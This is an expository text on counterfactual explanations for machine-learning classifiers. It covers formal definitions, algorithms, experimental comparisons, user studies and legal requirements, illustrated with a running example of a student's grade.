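The explanations in Ignatiev and colleagues' *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* list the features to change and their new values, and also the unchanged features that must keep their values.

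### Changed features, witness and support

A *conjunctive counterfactual explanation* (CFXp) has three parts: a set $\gamma$ of features to change, a witness $\mathbf{y}$ that supplies their new values, and a *support* $\delta$, which is a set of unchanged features. The witness has the same values as the instance outside $\gamma$, and the three parts must satisfy

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}.\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in \gamma} (x_i = y_i) \wedge \bigwedge_{i \in \delta} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow (\kappa(\mathbf{x}) = q)$$

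where *q* is the foil. If the foil is any other class, the condition ends with $\kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq c$ instead. "Conjunctive" refers to the "and" that joins the statements in the brackets. Features in neither $\gamma$ nor $\delta$ are *free*, which means that they can take any values, in any combination, without losing the foil. A set $\gamma$ is a weak CFXp if some witness and support satisfy the condition, and a CFXp if no proper subset of it is a weak CFXp.

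Three changes that give the student an A need different supports.

| Change | Must stay the same | Free |
|---|---|---|
| *R* to 9 | Nothing | *Q*, *X*, *H* |
| *Q* to 10 | *X* | *H*, *R* |
| *Q* to 25/3 | *X* and *H* | *R* |

A project mark of 9 is enough for an A by itself. With 10 in both the quiz and the exam, the weighted sum is 9 even without homework. With 25/3 in the quiz and 10 in the exam, the sum reaches 9 only with the half point from homework.

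### Why the changed features are the same as in a CXp

Suppose $\gamma$ is a weak CFXp. Its witness satisfies everything in the brackets and so gets the foil, which makes $\gamma$ a weak CXp. Conversely, suppose $\gamma$ is a weak CXp. It has a witness, and we can put all the unchanged features into the support. The brackets then describe only the witness, which gets the foil, so $\gamma$ is a weak CFXp. The two kinds of weak set are therefore the same, and so are the minimal ones. This holds for infinite domains and requires no measure of distance.

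The proof also shows a weakness in the definition, which allows a support to contain every unchanged feature. Such an explanation covers a single case and is no better than a counterfactual point. A CFXp is more useful when its support is small, but the definition does not require this, so the algorithm has to ensure it.

### Finding a small support

The algorithm first finds a CXp with the deletion procedure described earlier and keeps the witness from the last successful test. It then treats the witness as a new instance and looks for an AXp for it, a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the foil. This search keeps the changed features fixed at their values in the witness. The other features in the AXp are the support.

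Suppose the first step returned {Q} with a quiz mark of 10. The witness is (10, 10, 5, 8), and the program tests the other three marks:

1. If it frees *X*, an exam mark of 0 brings the grade back to B, so *X* has to stay.
2. If it frees *H*, the grade is still an A even with no homework, so *H* stays free.
3. If it also frees *R*, the grade is still an A, so *R* stays free.

The AXp is {Q, X} and the support is {X}. If *k* of the *m* features are in the CXp, this second step takes at most *m* − *k* tests.

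Skipping the changed features is safe because the CXp is minimal. Suppose the program could have freed one of them. The foil would then hold whatever value that feature took, including its present one. Putting it back would give a case with the foil that differs from the instance in fewer features than the CXp, which is impossible. So the set the program finds really is an AXp of the witness. (A companion proposition in the paper states that no AXp of the witness lies inside the CXp. It should allow the two to be equal. With the project mark at 9, {R} is both.)

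Between the two steps, the program can replace the witness with a better one that changes the same features. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest either minimizing the change or maximizing the margin by which the model's score for the foil exceeds the other scores. For this student, the first option gives a quiz mark of 25/3 and a support of {X, H}, while the second gives a quiz mark of 10 and a support of {X}.

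### A larger change can need less support

The effect is clearer for "why not a C?", where one CXp is {X, R}. Suppose the project mark falls to 6 in every case and the exam mark falls by different amounts.

| New exam mark | Must stay the same |
|---|---|
| 8 | *Q* and *H* |
| 7 | *Q* |
| 5 | *Q* or *H*, but not necessarily both |
| 4 | Nothing |

The project mark keeps the grade from falling below a C, so the grade can change only if the weighted sum reaches 7. If the exam mark is 4, full marks for the quiz and homework raise the sum only to 6.4. If the exam mark is 5, full marks for both would raise it to exactly 7, so either the quiz or the homework mark has to stay at 5. Which one the program reports depends on the order in which it tests them.

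A person who asks for advice therefore has to weigh how much to change against which other features must stay as they are, and no cost function in the earlier sections included the second consideration. Raising the quiz mark to 25/3 takes less revision than raising it to 10, but the student must still keep up their homework. A student who has already handed in all their homework would want the smaller change, while one with several assignments still to come might prefer to aim for 10. In this example, only a perfect quiz mark removes the need for homework, since a student with 9.9 and no homework would have a weighted sum of 8.97, which is too low.

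### Explanations that cover all the closest cases

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis gave the best-known philosophical account of statements like "if the quiz mark had been higher, the grade would have been an A". For Lewis, the statement is true if the grade is an A in *all* the closest cases where the quiz mark is higher. Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems*, apply this reading to classifiers, treating a case as closer the fewer features it changes.

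Ignatiev and colleagues turn it into a second kind of explanation, the *closest-world counterfactual*, which uses "or" to join all the cases that get another class with the fewest changes. For the student with the B, the closest cases each change one mark. There are infinitely many of them, but they reduce to "the quiz mark is at least 25/3, or the project mark is at least 9", with the other marks unchanged.

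A list like this covers both routes to an A and every mark that works on each route, whereas a CFXp covers one witness on one route. But the list doesn't cover cases further from the student's actual marks. A student with 25/3 in the quiz and no homework satisfies "the quiz mark is at least 25/3" and still gets a B. The conditional remains true on Lewis's account because that case changes two marks and so is not among the closest. A philosopher would accept this, since a case where the match was also wet doesn't refute "if I had struck the match, it would have lit", but a student whose homework mark is slipping needs to be told the support.

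The closest cases can also have different outcomes. The earlier student with marks (5, 10, 5, 0) gets a B and could get either an A or a C by changing the quiz mark alone. It would therefore be false to say "if it had not been a B, it would have been an A", or to say the same of a C. Liu and Lorini's framework has a similar gap. When a classifier lacks the information to decide a case, it can use the decision from the closest cases it can decide, but only if they all have the same decision.

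To compute the whole list, a program must find all the smallest CXps and then all the witnesses for each. Finding the shortest formula for the result is itself a hard problem. The list also leaves out any CXp that is not among the smallest, such as Susan's {weight, blood type}, even though every CXp can become a CFXp.

### Tests on 3,755 predictions

Ignatiev and colleagues tested both kinds of explanation on 21 public datasets with 7 to 60 features, taking up to 200 cases from each. For each dataset, they explained an XGBoost boosted-tree model (50 trees per class, with a depth of 3 or 4) and a ReLU network with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, which is tiny by current standards. They used a MaxSAT solver for the trees and a mixed-integer solver for the networks.

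The programs found a CFXp for every prediction. On the trees, this took 2.1 seconds on average, about as long as finding one CXp and one AXp separately. On the networks, it took 0.3 seconds. The search for closest-world counterfactuals, run only on the trees, took 52 seconds on average. That figure counts each of the 428 searches that timed out as five minutes, so the true average is higher. The median was 2.2 seconds, so the search is often fast but occasionally very slow.

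They also compared the number of changed features with three methods that return a single point: DiCE, Growing Spheres and the method of Wachter and colleagues. The averages below include only the predictions for which the point method returned a case that the model confirmed.

| Model | Point method | Features changed by the method | Features changed by the CFXp | CFXp changed no more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
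| XGBoost | DiCE | 2.31 | 1.97 | 87.2% |
| XGBoost | Growing Spheres | 3.51 | 1.97 | 95.3% |
| XGBoost | Wachter | 20.59 | 1.97 | 100% |
| ReLU | DiCE | 2.08 | 2.06 | 79.9% |
| ReLU | Growing Spheres | 9.84 | 1.88 | 97.2% |
| ReLU | Wachter | 20.12 | 1.98 | 99.7% |

DiCE missed one prediction out of 7,510, Growing Spheres 63 and the method of Wachter and colleagues 692.

This is not a general ranking, since the method of Wachter and colleagues minimises a scaled L1 distance. DiCE was about four times as fast as the CFXp search on the trees. DiCE and the Wachter method need a specific foil, so Ignatiev and colleagues ran them with every other class as the foil and kept the case with the fewest changes. This choice favours both methods.

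Only the comparison with DiCE is close, and its results vary a lot between datasets. For the networks, the CFXp changed no more features than DiCE in only 19% of cases on "promoters" and 25% on "zoo". In the other cases, the deletion procedure had not found the smallest CXp. The comparison counts the changed features but does not report how much their values change, so it cannot show whether the CFXps require larger changes.

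### How many features are free

On the trees, 58.3% of features were free on average, and only 0.2% of the CFXps covered the witness alone. This is partly because some models don't use most of their inputs. The trees for "promoters" use one of 58 features, so the other 57 are free for every prediction. Among the features that each tree uses, 48.9% were free.

The networks did much worse. Only 17.4% of features were free, and 21.8% of the explanations covered only the witness. One reason is that the solver may stop at any case that gets the foil, and 35% of the witnesses lay almost exactly on the boundary, where a small change in nearly any other feature would lose the foil. Choosing the witness with the widest margin raised the share of free features to 22.2% and lowered the share of explanations covering only the witness to 11.8%, but added about 4 milliseconds per explanation. The remaining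 gap probably comes from the networks themselves, whose ordinary AXps contained 20 features on average, compared with 9 for the trees.

Computing an AXp for a case from another method also gives a region. For DiCE's cases, the regions were about as large as those of the CFXps. But in 22.6% of the cases for trees and 9.2% for networks, the AXp left out a feature that DiCE had changed. Ignatiev and colleagues count this as a drawback, because the region does not include all the suggested changes. The omission is also useful to know about, because if the foil holds whatever value a changed feature takes, the person can leave that feature alone.

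None of these results covers categorical features, although the definition works for them unchanged. The experiments treat every column as a number, and the networks accept any value from 0 to 1 for each, so a yes-or-no feature could have the value 0.4 in a witness.

### The changed features keep exact values

A CFXp lets the free features vary but fixes the changed features at exact values. For example, "Raise the quiz mark to 10 and keep the exam mark at 10" holds for any homework and project marks, but may not hold for a quiz mark of 9.5. The region describes how much the other features can move, not how large the change has to be. Izza and colleagues identify this reliance on exact values as a limitation of logic-based explanations in general.

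The limitation matters less for trees, where the guarantee covers every value in the same interval between thresholds as the witness's value. A network has no such intervals, so someone who misses the exact value even slightly has no guarantee.

The support is just as strict, because it treats each feature as either completely free or completely fixed. With a quiz mark of 9, it fixes the student's homework mark at 5 because a mark of 0 would lose the A, even though any mark from 3 to 10 would keep it. The percentages above therefore understate how much people's other features can vary.

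Both problems have the same remedy, which is to widen the values in the witness's AXp with the procedure from the previous section. Starting from a quiz mark of 9, the program can reach either of these answers:

- a quiz mark of at least 25/3, a homework mark of at least 5 and an exam mark of 10;
- a quiz mark of at least 9, a homework mark of at least 3 and an exam mark of 10.

The first comes from widening the quiz before the homework, and the second from the opposite order. Either gives an A whatever the project mark is. Ignatiev and colleagues did not test this combination. For a forest, it should take about as much computation as inflating any other AXp, since the witness is just another instance.

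### Boxes of a chosen size

Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, approach the problem from the other side. They decide in advance how much room the person should have, and find the nearest case with that much room around it. In their example, a loan applicant hears that any salary from \$50,000 to \$54,200 would lead to approval, instead of hearing only about \$50,000. For a model with score *f* and threshold $\tau$, they solve

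$$\min_{\mathbf{x}}\ d(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{v}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{s}) \geq \tau \ \text{ for every } \mathbf{s} \text{ with } \|\mathbf{s}\| \leq \rho$$

Under the L∞ norm, the region is a box in which each feature can move by up to $\rho$ in either direction, independently of the others.

The condition covers infinitely many shifts $\mathbf{s}$, so the program adds them one at a time. Suppose the student with the B wants half a mark of room in every mark:

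1. The nearest case with an A has a project mark of 9.
2. The program looks for the worst shift within the box. Lowering all four marks by 0.5 brings the project mark to 8.5 and the grade to a B.
3. It searches again for the nearest case, now requiring an A both with and without that shift, and finds a project mark of 9.5.
4. The worst shift now leaves a project mark of 9, which is still an A, so the search ends.

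The box covers project marks from 9 to 10 and lets each of the other marks vary by half a mark either way, within the limits of the scale. A CFXp for the same change fixes the project mark at exactly 9 and lets the other marks take any value. Any project mark from 9 to 10 gives an A whatever the other marks are, so each method returns only part of the full answer.

Boxes are more helpful when the other features matter. If the project and exam marks can no longer change, the nearest box with half a mark of room in each direction is centred on a quiz mark of 9. Any quiz mark from 8.5 to 9.5 gives an A with any homework mark from 4.5 to 5.5. The student aims two thirds of a mark higher in the quiz than with the smallest change, but can still get an A with a slightly lower homework mark.

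Someone has to choose $\rho$, and using one value for all features raises the same problem of scale as using a distance. Maragno and colleagues scale every feature to run from 0 to 1. They also hold categorical features fixed, because a category can't shift by a small amount, and leave changes in category for future work.

The guarantee takes longer to compute than a single case. Maragno and colleagues ran 20 cases on each of three datasets without categorical features, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per case. Single trees and the smallest networks took a few seconds. With $\rho$ at 0.05 on the diabetes data, 13 of the 20 cases reached the time limit for a forest of 100 trees, and all 20 did for 100 boosted trees. A search that runs out of time can still return a case with a smaller box, whose size averaged 0.022 for the boosted trees.

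The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) discusses these boxes alongside methods that protect an explanation against retraining, but the boxes protect only against imprecise changes by the person. Maragno and colleagues show that, for a box of any size, a small change to a linear model can return the case at the box's centre to its original class.

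### Rules from a stand-in tree

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) presents LORE, which returns ranges for both the changed and unchanged features and needs only the model's outputs. LORE uses a genetic algorithm to generate about 1,000 artificial cases near the instance, aiming for equal numbers with each outcome, and fits a decision tree to the model's predictions for them. Each path in the tree to the other outcome is a candidate rule. LORE keeps the rules for which the instance fails the fewest conditions.

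In one of their examples, the tree refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. One rule leads to approval if the applicant is at most 25, works as a clerk and has an income above 900. The income condition gives the range that the income must move into, and the age and job conditions act as a support, with age as a range instead of an exact value. In form, this is closer to what an applicant needs than a CFXp or a box, and it easily handles categories such as jobs.

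But the rule is guaranteed to hold only for the stand-in tree. Guidotti and colleagues built changed cases from the rules and checked them on the original models, which were forests, neural networks and support vector machines. The tree and the model agreed on 58.8% of these cases on average, compared with 96.2% of the original instances. Other ways of generating the artificial cases led to agreement of only 35% to 50%.

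The figure is low partly because LORE moves each feature only just past the tree's threshold when it builds a changed case. The applicant above would therefore get an income barely over 900. If the model's real threshold is 950, the advice fails even though the tree is nearly right. Agreement was better across all the generated cases that the rules covered, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.76. An applicant who aimed well above 900 would probably have a better chance than 58.8%, but the rule doesn't specify how much higher the income must be.

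## Checking an explanation before it is used

A student who asks "why not an A?" can get a correct answer and still get another B, because someone rounded the target down, the student's homework marks fell, or the teacher changed the weights before the resit. Simple tests catch most of these problems before the student starts revising. The first should check that the suggested change makes the model output the foil (here, an A), because if it doesn't, it doesn't matter how realistic or readable the change is.

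### Run the rounded case through the model

The student with marks (*Q*, *X*, *H*, *R*) = (5, 10, 5, 8) needs a quiz mark of at least 25/3 for an A. Rounding this down to 8.33 loses the A, so it should be rounded up to 8.34, which gives a score of 9.002. In general, a program should round a minimum up and a maximum down, then run the model on the exact numbers it will print. If the model still returns the original class, the program has to move the values further past the boundary or search again.

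The check should run the model itself, because a score worked out by hand can differ from the one the program computes. A student with 10 in the quiz, 9 in the exam, 6 for homework and no project has a weighted sum of exactly 9. But a program that uses standard double-precision numbers and adds the three terms in that order gets 8.999999999999998, which is a B. The owner of the model could fix this by rounding scores before comparing them with 9, but anyone else has to explain the program as it is.

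Searches also often fail to reach the foil. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) used a method that steers the search towards typical members of the foil class. On boosted-tree models for three datasets, it reached the foil for 991 of 2,108 test cases, or 47%.

CEnt, a method by El Zini and colleagues, tries up to 50 candidates. If none of them changes the prediction, it reports a failure but still returns the last one, so a website that ignores the failure report will display advice that doesn't change the prediction. CEnt also shifts each changed number by a random margin around the threshold in its tree. Because the margin has a mean of 0, the method as printed would leave the number on the wrong side of the threshold about half the time.

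### Put the changed features back

An explanation may also ask for changes that the person doesn't need to make. Suppose a program suggests marks of (9, 9, 9, 8), which give exactly 9 and an A. To test each change, we put one mark at a time back to its original value:

| Mark put back | Weighted sum | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz, to 5 | 7.8 | B |
| Homework, to 5 | 8.6 | B |
| Exam, to 10 | 9.6 | A |

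The exam change is unnecessary, so we drop it. The homework change seemed necessary in this table, but only because the lower exam mark left no margin. With the exam back at 10, homework can also go back to 5, and the sum is still 9.2. We therefore have to restart the test after each change we remove.

Some changes can only be undone together, for example when two of them cancel each other out. With *k* changed features, there are 2ᵏ − 2 ways to undo some but not all of the changes. Testing them all takes 14 runs for four features and more than a million for twenty.

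Even the full test checks only the suggested values, as does the resetting step in Growing Spheres, so it can keep a change that would be unnecessary if the values were slightly different. The deletion procedure avoids this problem.

### Test the values inside a range

Testing the two ends of a range is not always enough. Suppose the student had not done the project, and someone claims that any other quiz mark would have changed the grade. The claim holds at both ends, since a mark of 0 gives a C and a mark of 10 gives an A. But a mark of 6 leaves the grade at B, so the claim is false.

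For a monotone model, the two-run test from the deletion procedure can also prove a claim about a range of values. One such claim is that the student gets an A with a quiz mark from 8.4 to 10, an exam mark of 10, a homework mark of at least 5 and any project mark. The lowest case it covers is (8.4, 10, 5, 0), with a score of 9.02, and the highest is (10, 10, 10, 10). Both get an A, which proves the claim. For forests and small networks, a solver can search the range for a case where the model does not predict the foil.

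If the model is available only through its outputs, the program has to sample. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that perturbation-based methods offer no guarantee for the classifier, but sampling can still put a likely upper limit on how much of a range fails. If 1% of a range fails, a random case passes with probability 0.99, and 299 random cases all pass with probability just under 5%. So 299 passes are fairly good evidence that less than 1% of the range fails. The program should also test the corners, because random cases seldom land there and failures are most likely near the edges. When a case fails, the program has to shrink or split the range to exclude it, then test the new range separately.

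### Allow for errors and for a new model

People rarely hit a target exactly. Suppose the student's quiz marks are normally distributed around the mark they aim for, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Aiming for 8.34 leads to an A about half the time, aiming for 9 about 91% of the time, and aiming for 9.5 about 99% of the time.

A program can run the same test on any model by adding typical errors to the changed features and counting how often the model still outputs the foil. If the count is low, the explanation needs a change that goes further past the boundary, or a different change. A categorical feature such as occupation can't be off by 5%, so the test has to replace the intended category with others the person might end up in, such as a neighbouring occupation.

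The model may also change before the person has finished. Suppose the student will resit the quiz next term, and the teacher is considering new weights.

| Weights for quiz, exam and homework | Quiz mark needed for an A |
|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 (current) | 8.33 |
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 8.57 |
| 0.25, 0.60, 0.15 | 9.00 |
| 0.30, 0.55, 0.15 | 9.17 |

A target of 8.4 works only with the current weights, while 9.2 works with all four sets of weights. A project mark of 9 also works with all four, because the weights don't apply to it.

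For a learned model, the equivalent test is to retrain it several times on different samples of the data and count how many versions predict the foil. Liedeker and colleagues compute a similar measure, the *oracle score*, by multiplying the foil's probability under the original model by its probability under a second model of a different type. A score above 0.5 means both probabilities are above 0.5. A lower score is ambiguous (0.45 could come from 0.67 and 0.67 or from 0.9 and 0.5), so it is better to report the two probabilities separately.

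Retraining a model on old data cannot show how new data or a change of policy would affect an explanation, so the explanation should include the model version and the date. A lender that wants applicants to rely on its advice could also promise to honour it for a few months.

### Compare the case with real records

In workshop slides, Aas (2026) cites a definition under which a counterfactual is realistic if it resembles the known data and keeps the correlations between features. The second condition is needed because values that are common separately can be rare together. Many people are 19 and many have a doctorate, but hardly any 19-year-olds have one.

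A common measure of resemblance is the average distance from the changed case to its five nearest training records. This average means little by itself, so the program should also calculate it for real records kept out of training, and flag the changed case if its average is higher than that of, say, 95% of them. The program can then search for another changed case closer to the training data.

A *trust score* also takes the classes into account. It divides the distance to the nearest records of any other class by the distance to the nearest records of the predicted class, so a score below 1 means the case is closer to another class. Suppose the records contain a B student with 5 on the quiz and 7 on the project, and an A student with 9 on both. Raising our student's project mark to 9 gives (5, 9), which is an L1 distance of 2 from the B student and 4 from the A student. Using only the nearest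 record of each class, the trust score is 0.5. The change still gives an A, because the grading formula is a written rule that applies to every case. A low score is more worrying for a learned model, because its output is unreliable far from any data.

Comparisons of methods may not properly test whether changed cases are realistic when features are categorical. Aas's experiments reduce every categorical feature to two values, the most frequent one and "other", because the competing methods can't handle more than two. A changed case with "other occupation" may look realistic, but the person doesn't know which occupation would have changed the result.

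Even a realistic case may be impossible for the person to reach. El Zini and colleagues count how often each method changes a fixed feature, such as race, or changes a feature in a forbidden direction, such as lowering someone's age. When the explanation is meant as advice, a single violation is enough to reject it. The best remedy is to add the missing constraint to the search, because if the forbidden change is simply deleted afterwards, the remaining changes may no longer produce the foil.

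### Test whether people understand it

An explanation can pass all these tests and still confuse its readers. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) studied this with an app that judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used three continuous features (units drunk, body weight and duration of drinking) and two categorical ones (gender, and a full or empty stomach).

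The 127 participants judged 40 cases and received the correct answer after each. One group also saw counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. Another group also saw causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group saw only the correct answer. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

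| | Counterfactual | Causal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers over both phases | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (summed ratings) | 27.83 | 22.79 | 25.86 |
| Trust (summed ratings) | 26.15 | 20.21 | 23.12 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, but not significantly more accurate than the causal group. Warren and colleagues report the difference from the control group as *d* = 0.22 (*d* is the difference in standard deviations), but calculating *d* from their group means and standard deviations gives more than 0.5. Half the cases were over the limit, so guessing would get 50% right, and the best group did not do much better than that. The counterfactual group was more satisfied with its explanations than the causal group (*d* = 0.76) and trusted the app more (*d* = 0.88), but it did not differ significantly from the control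 group on either scale.

The type of feature mattered more. In the second phase, people were much more accurate about gender than about units (*d* = 0.78), weight (0.96) or duration (0.96). From the first phase to the second, accuracy rose for gender (0.50) and stomach fullness (0.39) but not for any continuous feature.

The advantage did not depend significantly on which explanation people had seen, so the result does not show that counterfactual explanations work better for categories. The two categorical features had only two values each, whereas the cases contained 36 different weights and 60 different durations. Warren and colleagues suggest that the number of values may matter more than the type of feature. If so, an occupation with forty possible values could be as hard to learn about as body weight. The explanations for continuous features gave only one new value, found in steps of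 15 kg, 15 minutes or one unit, so participants never saw where the limit was.

Warren, Byrne and Keane (2024) extended this work in *Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems*. A doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), reports further experiments with 136 and 211 participants and again finds that people understand categorical features more easily than continuous ones. It proposes using categories in explanations. For example, a lender might tell an applicant to move from a "bad" credit score to a "good" one instead of from 3.4 to 4.6. But a category can hide the exact threshold. If a "good" quiz mark starts at 8, our student could get a good mark of 8.2 and still have a B. Writing "a very good quiz mark (8.4 or more)" keeps the threshold and is just as easy to read.

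In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested whether counterfactual ranges help. They asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices using a random forest's predictions. Each participant saw the predictions with either no explanation, feature importance scores, a counterfactual point, or a counterfactual range covering 10% of a feature's scale.

1. In the first 20 trials, participants saw the prediction and the explanation, then estimated the true price. Only the group with ranges had significantly smaller errors than the control group, by about 0.16 standard deviations on a transformed scale. The group with points improved by 0.12, which was not significant.
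2. In the next 20, they had to estimate both the price and the forest's prediction without seeing either the prediction or an explanation first. The groups did not differ significantly.
3. In the last 30, they chose whether the forest or they themselves would estimate the price. The group with ranges chose the forest significantly more often than the control group, but not when three of the ten features were hidden.

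Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are clearly superior, but they also report no significant differences between the types of explanation. Improvements of 0.16 and 0.12 are almost the same, even though only one reached significance. The results support giving people ranges rather than no explanation, but only weakly suggest that ranges are better than points. Choosing the forest more often is a good sign only if the forest is accurate enough to justify it, and the study did not vary its accuracy. The explanations kept the postcode, energy efficiency and monument status fixed, so the study provides little evidence about sets of categories.

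Automatic measures cannot replace asking people. Liedeker and colleagues had 167 participants rate 85 counterfactual cases for accuracy, clarity, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, and compared the ratings with seven common measures. Across all cases, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating (*r* = 0.31). Correlations for the number of changed features and the distance were below 0.1 in absolute value.

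Participants seemed to prefer fewer and smaller changes in the mushroom dataset, but changes that covered more of the important features in the obesity dataset. This reading assumes that Liedeker and colleagues reversed the ratings before analysing them, since 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 "definitely no". With 25 to 30 cases per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large correlations.

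*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analyses 206 people's ratings of explanations for satisfaction and seven other qualities, including feasibility, completeness and fairness. It argues that distance and the number of changes do not fully capture what people prefer. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) uses interviews with 43 people to build a model of users' preferences. The model picked the user's preferred explanation in 84% of cases.

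Readers may prefer an explanation that gives them the wrong idea. A better test than preference is to ask them what would happen in cases the explanation doesn't mention, as Warren and colleagues did. If readers say they are satisfied but predict the wrong outcomes, the wording needs to change. The questions should include values just above and just below the threshold for continuous features, and values the explanation leaves out for categorical ones.

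### What the law asks for

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) means by "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.

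According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how. It "could in particular be appropriate" to tell the customer how far a variation in the data would have led to a different result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

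The reference to the extent of a variation suggests that a bare list such as {Q} may not give the person enough information. But the word "could" means that stating the extent is one suitable form of explanation, not a requirement in every case. The press release does not specify whether the company should give the smallest change, one example or a full range, or whether it should state the direction of the change and which other data must stay the same. A single counterfactual point would arguably be enough.

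Under Regulation B, a US lender that refuses credit must disclose its principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation requires these reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence", so it need not state whether a value was too high or too low, or by how much. The interpretation does not set a number of reasons, but it states that more than four are unlikely to help.

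Like a CXp, "length of residence" names a feature without giving its value. But a CXp is not necessarily a lawful reason for a refusal, because changing a feature could reverse the refusal even if that feature was not one of the principal reasons for it.

### An explanation of the B grade

Suppose the teacher marks in tenths, and that next term the student can resit the quiz or revise the project but cannot retake the exam. Suppose also that the records of 200 past students include 12 with at least 9 in the quiz, at least 9.5 in the exam and between 4 and 6 for homework, and 15 with between 4 and 6 in the quiz and at least 9 for the project. The student could then receive this explanation:

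> You got a B because your final score was 8, and an A needs 9. You would have got an A with a quiz mark from 8.4 to 10 instead of 5, provided your exam mark was still 10 and your homework mark was 5 or more, whatever your project mark. You would also have got an A with a project mark from 9 to 10 instead of 8, whatever your other marks. These ranges use this term's weights of 30% for the quiz, 60% for the exam and 10% for homework. If you resit the quiz, we suggest aiming for 9.5, to allow for a slightly lower mark on the day and for the changes to the weights that we are considering.

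The calculations behind it are as follows.

| Check | Cases tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Quiz 8.4; project 9 | Scores of 9.02 and 9, both an A |
| Unnecessary changes | Quiz back to 5; project back to 8 | Score of 8 each time, a B |
| Quiz range | (8.4, 10, 5, 0) and (10, 10, 10, 10) | Both an A, so every case between them is too |
| Project range | (0, 0, 0, 9) and (10, 10, 10, 10) | Both an A, so every case between them is too |
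| Errors | Quiz target of 9.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 | An A about 99% of the time |
| New weights | Quiz 9.5 under all four sets of weights | Lowest score 9.10, an A |
| Real records | Similar past students | 12 for the quiz, 15 for the project |

The teacher can test the wording by asking a few students two questions. Would 8.2 in the quiz have been enough for an A if the other marks had stayed the same? Would 9 for the project have been enough without any homework? Students who understand the explanation will answer no to the first and yes to the second.
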